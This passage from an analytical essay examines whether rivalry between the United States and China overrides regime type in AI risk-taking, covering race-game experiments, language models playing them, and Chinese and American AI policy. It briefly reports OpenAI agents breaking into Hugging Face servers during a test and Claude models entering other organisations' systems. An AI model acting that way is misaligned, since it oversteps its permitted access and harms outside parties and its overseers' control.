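|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −7% |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

In the last two rows, players who are ahead take more risks. A likely reason is that choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who always choose it. The lead was not randomly assigned, so the regressions cannot fully separate its effect from that of the habits that produced it.

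The opponent's choices raise a similar problem, because two players in a pair influence each other from the first round. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a type of model that gives each pair its own baseline. In that model, the opponent's coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) and the coefficient for position is −0.286 (p = 0.064), so neither is significant at the 5% level. This test may be too strict, since a pair's baseline partly reflects how the two players affected each other.

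Another difficulty is that the setback rule exempts losers, so a player who is far behind and expects to lose sees no risk in choosing Unsafe. A country that is behind in AI can still have an accident. The setback also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas a serious AI accident could harm the rival and everybody else.

Every player had a rival, so the experiment has no comparison group to show how much competition itself adds to risk-taking. The players also all decided alone, and without a second decision rule the experiment cannot measure anything like a regime effect or test the override claim.

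### Language models in the same race

Heads of government rarely take part in experiments, so AI language models are a tempting substitute. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven models and the human participants played the two-player race. The table gives the rate of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds and the information that best predicted a player's next choice.

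| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Position in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | Opponent's last choice |
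| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but hardly responded to its opponent. Claude Sonnet 5 responded to its opponent much as people did, but chose Unsafe less than half as often as they did. The models were also more uniform than people. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, people used all eleven and Claude Opus 5 used two.

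Telling a model to play a very risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised its Unsafe rate by between 50 and 98 percentage points, while people's measured taste for risk made almost no difference. An experiment that told a model to play a dictator would therefore probably reveal more about what the model associates with dictators than about dictatorship itself.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. They did not give this test to the seven models in the table, so it is unclear how well those models could follow the game.

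Theory is no better as a substitute for human participants. Fernández Domingos and Han built a simulation in which strategies that earn more points spread through a population. In its main version, simulated players choose Unsafe 99% of the time at the 10% maximum, 98% at the 60% maximum and 2% at the 90% maximum. Human participants chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The simulation comes close to the human results only when points have much less influence on which strategies spread.

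### Changing who decides

Researchers can also assign institutions in the laboratory, at least on a small scale. The economists Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, used a game of bluff. One side learns from a coin toss whether it is strong or weak, then escalates or concedes. If it escalates, the other side must fight or back down without knowing its opponent's strength. Some participants played alone. Others played in teams of five that decided either by majority vote or under a rule that selected the risky option unless all five members voted against it.

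In all four versions of the game, the voting rule had opposite effects on the two sides. Members of weak teams voted to escalate less often under the second rule than under majority rule, apparently because a single vote could commit the whole team. Teams that had to respond to an escalation fought more often under the second rule.

Simple arithmetic shows why "a committee" is not a single kind of institution. Suppose each person favours the risky option 30% of the time under low pressure and 70% under high pressure, and that five members vote independently:

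| Decision rule | Low pressure | High pressure |
|---|---|---|
| One leader | 30% | 70% |
| Majority of five | 16% | 84% |
| Risky option unless all five refuse | 83% | 99.8% |
| Risky option only if all five agree | 0.2% | 17% |

A majority committee is 14 points safer than a single leader under low pressure and 14 points riskier under high pressure, although its members have the same opinions as the leader. An experimenter who recorded only the teams' decisions might conclude that pressure had changed how committees think. Kim and colleagues also recorded the votes, but they did not test the last rule in the table, which gives every member a veto over risk.

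In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer and colleagues ran three group experiments on biases that favour conflict, such as gambling to avoid a loss. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether they had a hierarchy or decided as equals. Kertzer applied the finding to the invasion of Ukraine in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), and argued that deliberating in a group would probably not have reduced this kind of risk-taking. The experiments are evidence against the idea that consulting others is enough to make a leader cautious. They are much weaker evidence against Weeks's theory, in which colleagues restrain a leader because they can remove him.

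### An experiment on pressure and institutions

The dispute calls for an experiment that randomly assigns both position in the race and the decision rule.

1. Every team has five members, so that a difference between rules cannot come from the number of people.
2. Half the teams start two steps ahead of their rival and half start two steps behind.
3. A third of the teams have a leader who decides alone. Another third have a leader whom the other four can replace by majority vote after any round, at the cost of the leader's bonus. The remaining teams decide every move by majority vote.
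4. The rival is a recording of an earlier team's choices, the same for everyone, and the participants know this. A reckless leader then cannot provoke the rival, so pressure does not become a post-treatment variable.
5. A setback can strike any team, wherever it finishes.

The number to watch is the Unsafe rate under a leader who decides alone minus the rate under a leader whom the team can remove. With invented figures, in percentage points, the main views predict:

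| View | Gap when ahead | Gap when behind |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure overrides institutions | 20 | about 0 |
| Institutions matter equally at any pressure | 20 | 20 |
| Institutions matter most under pressure | 5 | 20 |
| Removable leaders fear looking weak | 20 | −15 |

The comparison between a lone leader and a committee works the same way, as long as the experimenter accounts for how combining votes itself affects the committee's choices. All four views are compatible with teams taking more risks when they start behind, so that result alone would not favour any of them. If the gap between institutions were near zero whether teams started ahead or behind, the most likely explanation would be that the institutions created in the laboratory were too weak to matter. The claim that systemic pressure overrides regime effects would then remain untested.

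If the true gap is zero, the experiment would need about 3,000 people, with about 100 teams in each of the six conditions, to show that the gap is smaller than 10 percentage points. Showing that it is smaller than 5 points would take about 12,000 people. These estimates assume that teams' Unsafe rates vary as much as individual players' rates did in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, where the standard deviation was about 24 percentage points.

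Random assignment also leaves out the process by which real regimes select their leaders, which is part of Weeks's explanation for why personalist regimes are belligerent. An experiment with leaders chosen by lot would therefore measure only how far institutions restrain whoever holds power. An extra condition in which members compete to become leader could test the selection effect.

### Officials and politicians as participants

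Several studies have put people with relevant experience into parts of such a design. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a war game about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons with 580 players. According to the archive record, Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game*, the players came from government, the military, industry and universities and formed 115 teams. The proposed experiment would need 600 teams. The game varied weaknesses in the computer systems that control nuclear forces. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), teams advised an American president in a crisis with China, and the researchers randomly assigned how accurate a new AI weapon was and how well its crew had trained. Neither game varied who had the power to decide.

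In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) came closer to assigning pressure to real politicians. British Members of Parliament read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned against helping the Estonians. They were randomly assigned a vague warning, an explicit nuclear threat, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated system would carry out. Explicit threats made the politicians more willing to give in. Fear of punishment therefore made them more cautious, as a rival's strength did in most of Layne's crises, and experimenters should not equate it with fear of falling behind. The participants all belonged to one parliament, so the study could not compare institutions.

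Surveys come closer to measuring the fear of falling behind. In a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults, 39% supported developing AI weapons, and 53% did if another country was developing them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). This suggests that rivalry affects public opinion in a democracy, but a poll of one country cannot show whether rivalry affects a personalist leader more or less.

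The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 current and former officials, officers and technical experts for *AI and the Future of National Security*. According to its summary, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 61% of them put the probability of an AI catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept for American leadership in AI. Researchers could turn this question into an experiment by telling a random half of the respondents that the United States was a year ahead of China and the other half that it was a year behind. With only 111 respondents, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 26 percentage points or more between the two halves.

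## What AI policy in China and the United States shows so far

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese leaders saw that their AI companies had fallen behind American ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good as the best American ones, and many Americans realised how small their lead had become. Because each rival surprised the other and their regimes are very different, the two events resemble the comparison that studies of sudden shocks require. They are limited evidence, though, because there was only one surprise on each side and much else changed in both countries in the same months.

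The same party has ruled China throughout, so the Chinese record can show how pressure affects risk-taking under that regime, but not how the regime itself affects it.

### Four periods of Chinese policy

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. They argue that China's leaders loosen the rules when they believe Chinese technology is behind and tighten control when they believe it is strong.

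| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind | About 6.5% growth a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | 2.3% growth in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, crackdown on technology companies |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind | 3.1% growth in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softened rule on generative AI, national AI law delayed |
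| From early 2025 | At the frontier | Weak | Labels on AI-generated content, closer supervision of DeepSeek |

If looser rules mean more risk-taking, systemic pressure would produce this pattern. The main alternative explanation is economic growth, because a government with a weak economy has its own reasons to spare companies. Singer and Sheehan write that confidence and growth moved together until 2025, which would make their effects impossible to separate. But in their figures, growth averaged 4.6% from 2020 to 2022, well below the 6.5% of the first period, while control tightened. This favours confidence over growth as the explanation for the first change. However, officials also had more AI products to regulate by 2021 than in 2017, and hundreds of millions of people were by then getting their news and shopping suggestions from algorithms.

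Four periods contain only three changes. If policy were unrelated to confidence, and each change had an even chance of matching confidence, all three would match one time in eight. Even this figure overstates the evidence. If each policy reversal starts a new period, loose and strict periods must alternate. If confidence also alternates, the two series agree in every period or in none, so they would match perfectly by chance half the time.

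A better test would measure confidence without looking at policy. One option is the *capability gap*, or how far a state's best AI models are ahead of or behind a rival's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) cites Stanford University figures for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 and by 0.3 points a year later. By this measure, the pressure on China had mostly gone before DeepSeek released R1, but Singer and Sheehan date the change in leaders' confidence to the release itself.

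The fourth period should be the most informative because confidence and growth now predict opposite policies. If growth determined policy, a weak economy should have kept the rules loose, but the early signs pointed to control. In March 2025 regulators adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. Provincial officials reportedly began screening DeepSeek's investors, and some of its employees reportedly surrendered their passports. However, regulators had published a draft of the labelling rules in September 2024, four months before R1, so the model cannot have prompted them. Taking an engineer's passport protects secrets from a rival, which makes equal sense whether a government feels threatened or secure.

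### From a strict draft to a softer rule

The biggest change came in 2023. In April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft rule on generative AI that required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed changes, and companies lobbied quietly, especially Baidu, which had released a chatbot to invited users in March. The final rule, issued in July, dropped the truth requirement and, according to Abiri, a general requirement to obtain licences in advance. It kept algorithm filings, security assessments and the duty to respect "core socialist values".

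China's regulator published its strict draft rules more than four months after ChatGPT appeared, which complicates the usual account that ChatGPT frightened Chinese leaders into loosening control. Someone who measured the response in April 2023 would conclude that the shock had tightened policy. Singer and Sheehan explain that officials at first followed their established habits, so the pressure took time to work. That is plausible, but if researchers can choose the length of the delay afterwards, they can fit the explanation to almost any sequence of events.

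The result also depends on the starting point. China had no rule written specifically for chatbots in November 2022, so even the final version added restrictions. It was softer only when compared with the April draft, and a regulator may write a strict draft because it expects to soften it later.

Several other things could explain the softening:

- **The economy.** Growth of 3.1% in 2022 was the second-lowest in at least forty years, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, a month before the final rule.
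- **Protests.** Demonstrations against pandemic lockdowns spread in the same weeks as ChatGPT, so timing cannot separate their effects.
- **Chip controls.** In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. This confounds the effect of ChatGPT but not the effect of systemic pressure, because the controls were themselves pressure from a rival.
- **Lobbying.** Companies may have wanted lighter rules for commercial reasons alone. If they lobbied because ChatGPT had put them behind, lobbying is a post-treatment variable and not a confounder.
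- **Personal rule.** China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and Xi Jinping secured a third term as party leader in October 2022. The regime was therefore changing too. A steady concentration of power cannot by itself explain rules that loosen, tighten and loosen again, but it could change how strongly the state reacts to pressure.

Comparing AI with industries in which China faced no foreign race, such as food delivery, would help separate the effect of rivalry from a general easing of regulation. The government also began to require assessments of how new regulations of all kinds would affect the economy, which is some sign of a general easing. The 2023 episode shows that this regime can relax its controls when it has strong reasons to, but not how much of that relaxation was due to rivalry with the United States.

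### Whether censorship measures appetite for catastrophe

Most of the rules in Singer and Sheehan's periods concern what citizens read and watch. The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms told companies to promote "positive energy", and the 2023 rule on deepfakes required labels and users' real names. Relaxing such requirements makes a chatbot more likely to discuss Tiananmen, but it does not obviously raise the risk that people will lose control of an AI system or use one to design a weapon.

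The two concerns even moved in opposite directions. While regulators eased the content rules after 2022, a growing number of senior Chinese academics with government connections began warning of catastrophic risks. China attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and in July 2024 a major party meeting called for a system to supervise AI safety. Singer and Sheehan report that progress was slow and mostly limited to scientists. Still, a researcher who measured risk-taking by content rules would record a rise in these years, while one who measured it by official attention to catastrophic risk would record a slight fall.

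Content rules can loosen for reasons unrelated to risk or rivalry. Singer and Sheehan suggest that Chinese officials may have come to see chatbots as less threatening than social media, because a chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one person while a viral post reaches millions. The regulator registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. The increase may reflect more confidence in censorship as much as more tolerance of danger.

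Content rules have some bearing on catastrophic risk. A long approval process delays new models whatever its purpose, and officials who learn to inspect models for banned speech may later inspect them for dangerous abilities. But the four periods mainly show how much political control the party gives up when it wants growth, which is different from accepting a greater chance of disaster. A democracy that never censored chatbots also has no equivalent control to give up.

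### The repeal that came before the shock

In the American case, the order of events matters most. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it, and a history written a few years later could easily present the repeal as a reaction to DeepSeek.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
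| July 2024 | The Republican platform promises to repeal Biden's order |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump takes office and revokes the order |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs a new order that calls for an AI action plan |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, loses about 17% of its market value |
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance warns a summit in Paris against "excessive regulation" |

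DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, but Trump's party had promised the repeal six months earlier. Investors with billions of dollars at stake took a week to react to the model. R1 therefore cannot have caused the repeal or the decision to write an action plan, although it may have influenced the plan's contents.

A careless choice of comparison dates could produce a large false effect. Suppose a researcher scores American oversight at 60 out of 100 in December 2024, 30 on 24 January 2025 and 25 in March. Comparing December with March would attribute the whole 35-point fall to DeepSeek, but at most 5 points of it came after the shock registered. The new president's own plans could explain even those 5 points, because they followed the change of administration.

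Rivalry in general may still have contributed to the repeal. According to Abiri, the administration justified it by saying that Biden's "onerous" requirements threatened American technological leadership. But five days before leaving office, Biden also insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI, and he wanted safeguards. As with Eisenhower and Kennedy after Sputnik, regime type cannot explain why the two presidents differed. Systemic pressure cannot explain it either, because they faced the same rival in the same month, so the difference lay in the leaders and their parties.

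Events later in 2025 are a little more informative. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. In July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A legislature blocked deregulation a few months after a rival's breakthrough, when institutions should matter least under the override claim. But many senators wanted to protect their states' powers, or laws about children and artists, so the vote may have had little to do with dangerous AI.

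Any difference between China's reaction to ChatGPT and America's reaction to DeepSeek could be due to their regimes or simply to China being behind in AI and the United States ahead. China learned from ChatGPT that it was behind, whereas the United States learned from DeepSeek that its lead was shrinking. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

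### Race talk as a cause and as a pretext

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, describes how rivalry might weaken rules in any regime. Officials and companies describe AI as a contest for national survival. Any rule that slows domestic developers then seems to help the enemy, so legislators find it hard to vote for. As each government weakens its rules, the other takes this as another reason to hurry, and both become less safe. Abiri calls the result mutually assured deregulation.

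Talk of an AI race rests on the belief that an extra month of speed adds more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri argues that this can be true only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies substantially, and arriving first brings more security than hurried deployment destroys. He disputes all three conditions. In the ranking based on users' votes, for example, the American lead halved about every five months in 2024, so a government that gave up oversight for such a lead would benefit only briefly.

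Even if Abiri is right that deregulation does more harm than good, that doesn't show that race talk *causes* it. A company that dislikes a rule for commercial reasons may mention China because the argument works, and a politician who dislikes regulation may repeat it for the same reason. Abiri writes that the belief survives because it "serves powerful interests". In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2025 Google argued, partly on national security grounds, for a federal law to override state rules on advanced models. In both cases the appeal to the national interest supported what the company wanted anyway.

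Counting how often companies mention China cannot show whether they are sincere, because sincere and insincere companies would both mention it. Costly actions are better evidence. New export restrictions cost Nvidia about $8 billion in sales in one quarter, according to figures that Abiri cites, and a government that invoked China only to please technology companies would be unlikely to impose them. So some American officials do act on the rivalry. But export controls work by slowing China, so they do not show that the same officials would accept more danger at home.

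Companies would not use China as a pretext unless legislators or voters feared it, so pressure from a rival may matter even when those who cite it are insincere. In that case, the pressure works through domestic politics, and its effect could differ between regimes.

The evidence from Beijing is thinner. Abiri acknowledges that scholars must infer Chinese motives from public statements and revised rules, because they cannot see internal debates. Like Singer and Sheehan, he relies heavily on the softened rule of July 2023, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. In an April 2025 speech, Xi called AI a strategic technology and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Abiri presents the speech as race rhetoric, while Singer and Sheehan treat the warning as a sign of rising concern about safety.

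The European Union, a group of democracies worried about its competitiveness, has delayed some of its AI rules, which seems to support Abiri's argument but is weak evidence of willingness to risk catastrophe. In July 2026, according to The National Law Review, the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. However, the technical standards that companies needed were also late, and most of these duties concern uses such as hiring and credit.

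### What the break-in of July 2026 changed

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This shock differed from ChatGPT and DeepSeek because it gave governments new information about the danger of the technology itself.

A government can become more cautious while the pressure on it stays the same. Suppose it gains 10 points by moving fast to keep up with a rival and would lose 200 in a catastrophe. If it believes that moving fast adds a 4% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is 8 points and it moves fast. If an accident raises its estimate to 6%, the expected loss is 12 points and it slows down, although the gain from keeping up is still 10. A researcher who measured only the rival's strength would not see why the government slowed down and might wrongly attribute the change to its institutions.

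China's statements in the following months partly fit this explanation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a model's whole life. Developers would also have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Eastmoney's *AI Safety Challenges Need All Countries* (2026) reports that Wang pointed to several AI safety incidents worldwide that year. ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026) linked the timing to the Hugging Face break-in and to Anthropic's discovery that its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems three times in more than 141,000 evaluations.

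But some of this language was older. *China Will Explore Cooperation on AI Regulation* (Zhou, 2026) reports that on 17 June, before the break-in, a deputy head of the same agency promised to explore cooperation on regulation and to guard against AI safety risks. On 31 July, in a briefing mostly about innovation, the agency's spokesman promised to speed up the AI law, according to TMTPost's *NDRC: AI Law to Be Accelerated*. The break-in can therefore explain at most what November added, chiefly the detailed standards and disclosure duties. The November package also did more than tighten rules, since Wang announced transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under lighter rules.

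Confidence would also explain the November package. ifeng reports that China accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads of open AI models over the past year, overtaking the United States at 15.8%. On Singer and Sheehan's account, the party would be expected to reassert control at that point, whether or not there had been an accident.

The break-in also changed the pressure on some officials. To an American official it was mainly a warning about the country's own laboratories, but to a Chinese official it also showed that American agents could break into foreign computer systems, which is a reason to hurry. The same event may have given Beijing more reason for both caution and haste, so Chinese behaviour afterwards shows only which effect was larger.

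### Who wants to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). These statements are compatible with the idea that competition forces everyone to take risks, because a competitor that could not stop alone but wanted everyone to stop together would say the same thing. Amodei had told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, and a slowdown that applied to all sides would avoid that problem.

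Appeals for safety can be self-serving too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The leader benefits if everyone slows down. This motive explains Amodei's appeals better than Altman's, since Altman's company was losing ground by Karpf's own account. But all established companies may benefit from rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

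David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, objected to the proposal, but not because of China. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the laboratories to slow down on their own and preferred product liability to a system of government approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the fears "a panic". If he had thought that any delay would give China the victory, he would not have invited the two leading American companies to slow down. His resistance to regulation seems to come from his view of government rather than from pressure from a rival.

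Trump cited China when he told reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). In Singer and Sheehan's account, Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel ahead, whereas Trump felt ahead and refused to. That difference could be a regime effect, but China's controls mostly concern speech, unlike those Trump rejected, and another American president might have decided otherwise. Trump's statement is also a problem for measuring pressure by the capability gap, because the size of the gap cannot predict what a government will do if being behind and being ahead are both reasons to hurry.

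Three days after rejecting brakes on AI, Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading AI companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the results. The meeting, held five weeks before the midterm elections, was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, so accountability to voters may have made the president more cautious. If so, it led only to a voluntary agreement, which he called "morally binding".

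The evidence from relations between the two governments is similarly mixed. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said that both countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

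The statements fit both explanations equally well, because each regime occupies only one of the two positions. The difference could reflect a party that likes control and a government that dislikes regulation. It could also arise because a state that is behind has more to gain from common limits and the leader has more to lose, whatever their institutions.

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Their countries' rivalry had not eased. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. Two very different regimes can therefore endorse the same limit under pressure. The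 agreement would be stronger evidence of restraint if either military had been planning to leave humans out of these decisions.

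## Which evidence could settle the question for AI

Almost every episode in the AI record fits at least two explanations, and researchers mostly chose their measures after they knew what the governments had done. A registered study avoids the second problem because researchers publish their measures, predictions and method of analysis before the events happen, so nobody can later pick the outcome or the delay that suits a favourite theory. Researchers could register a study of AI now and wait for the next breakthroughs, agreements and accidents.

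Researchers would first have to classify China's regime. Weeks expected a machine, in which other civilian elites can remove the leader, to be about as cautious as a democracy, and a boss regime, in which they can't, to take more risks. If the researchers count China as a machine, then finding no difference between China and the United States supports the regime explanation as much as the override claim. Experts could classify China by answering the eight questions behind Weeks's index every January, before they know the year's decisions.

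### Acts that outsiders can count

A government gives up almost nothing by promising to win a race or to put safety first, so the study should count acts that require more sacrifice and affect the actual danger, such as dropping a safety test or stopping a profitable company.

| Outcome | Sign of risk-taking | What outsiders can see in a democracy | What outsiders can see in a party-state |
|---|---|---|---|
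| Required tests before release | The government drops a test or lets a developer skip it | Laws, court cases and some test reports | Published rules and lists of approved services, but few results |
| Safety duties | The government postpones or waives them | Formal delays, usually with reasons | Differences between draft and final rules, but not private instructions |
| Time between training and deployment | The interval shrinks | Company disclosures and leaks | Fewer disclosures, and leaks |
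| Power to halt training | The government lacks it, or does not use it when its own conditions are met | Statutes, hearings and lawsuits | Very little, because the party can stop a company without a specific law |

AI testing shows how hard the comparison is. The American and British governments set up institutes that test AI models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and does not seem equipped to test models itself. Some of its member institutions do run tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. Outsiders who find no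 published result for a Chinese model cannot tell whether it was untested, tested badly, or tested well with the result kept private.

Secrecy can create a false regime effect. Suppose a democracy and a party-state each waive a required test on 20% of occasions in calm periods and on 40% after a rival's breakthrough. Outsiders learn of 80% of the democracy's waivers and 30% of the party-state's. They would record a rise from 16% to 32% for the democracy and from 6% to 12% for the party-state. The democracy would seem more reckless and more sensitive to pressure, although the two governments behaved identically.

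The recorded rate doubles in both countries, so comparing ratios gives the right answer as long as each country's secrecy stays constant. But the party-state may become more secretive after the breakthrough. If outsiders then learn of only 15% of its waivers, its recorded rate stays at 6% and it appears not to have reacted.

Counting safe acts instead of dangerous ones reverses the bias. If both governments complete every test, but outsiders hear of 80% of the democracy's tests and 30% of the party-state's, the democracy appears to skip 20% of its tests and the party-state 70%. A study should therefore report both counts and, if the difference between the countries changes direction from one count to the other, treat that difference as a product of secrecy.

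A few measures do not depend on what a government discloses. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and test whether it refuses dangerous requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports such a test by SaferAI, a non-profit. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was set. Researchers could repeat the test on every major open-weight release from either country and look for changes after each shock. The results would show what a government allowed its companies to publish, but not whether any official had considered the matter.

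Researchers can also roughly estimate the interval between training and deployment from public information. They can ask a model about recent events to estimate when its training data end, then compare that date with its public release date. This works for both American and Chinese models, but developers sometimes add newer material late in training, which makes the interval look shorter than it was.

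If a study tests four independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. The researchers should therefore name one outcome as the main test. Waivers and postponements of safety duties are the best candidate, because a government decides them directly. The study should also fix the period of observation, say twelve months after each shock, because the result can depend on when it is measured. For example, the Chinese rule on generative AI looked strict five months after ChatGPT's release and softer three months later.

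### The measured gap and the gap leaders believe in

The capability gap between the United States and China is the obvious measure of pressure. Every model at the frontier of an index kept by Epoch AI, a research group, since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, in data up to December 2025. Caixin Global (2026) reports a Stanford University estimate that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart, which Caixin describes as near parity. Both estimates can be correct, because a small difference in scores may take months to make up.

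Most of the newer estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Epoch AI collects estimates from its own index in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

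| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

These figures are only a rough guide to the gap between the two states, which could be larger or smaller than any of them. The 93-day figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, so an American company also contributes to the lag of open models. Some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed, and laboratories in both countries may have stronger unreleased models.

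The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would explain the difference. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the Artificial Analysis index may not quite represent the true frontier, because an average can hide one test on which a model does much worse. A study could use a public index to estimate what leaders probably hear and a private test to estimate what the models can do.

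Governments act on how large they believe the gap between their AI models and a rival's is, and that belief can change faster than the models do. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety in Silicon Valley* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought it could narrow China's gap with the United States within weeks. *After Two Silent Months, Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face?*, by the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026), said K3 had cut the lag from more than a year to about four months. But on Epoch AI's index the average lag had been about four months since January, so K3 may have affected opinions about the gap more than the gap itself.

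American companies then released several strong models, and some people in China asked whether their country's models were finished. K3.1 Pro came out in late October. According to She, Artificial Analysis expected it to narrow the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the scores as 55 for Kimi and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Within about three months, many observers believed first that the gap was closing, then that it was widening, and then that it was closing again.

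The two governments may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI capability can't be counted the way planes or missiles can. If both governments believe they are behind, both are under pressure, but a researcher who used a single number for the gap would record pressure on only one. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They note that the American government repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if it believes the race is close.

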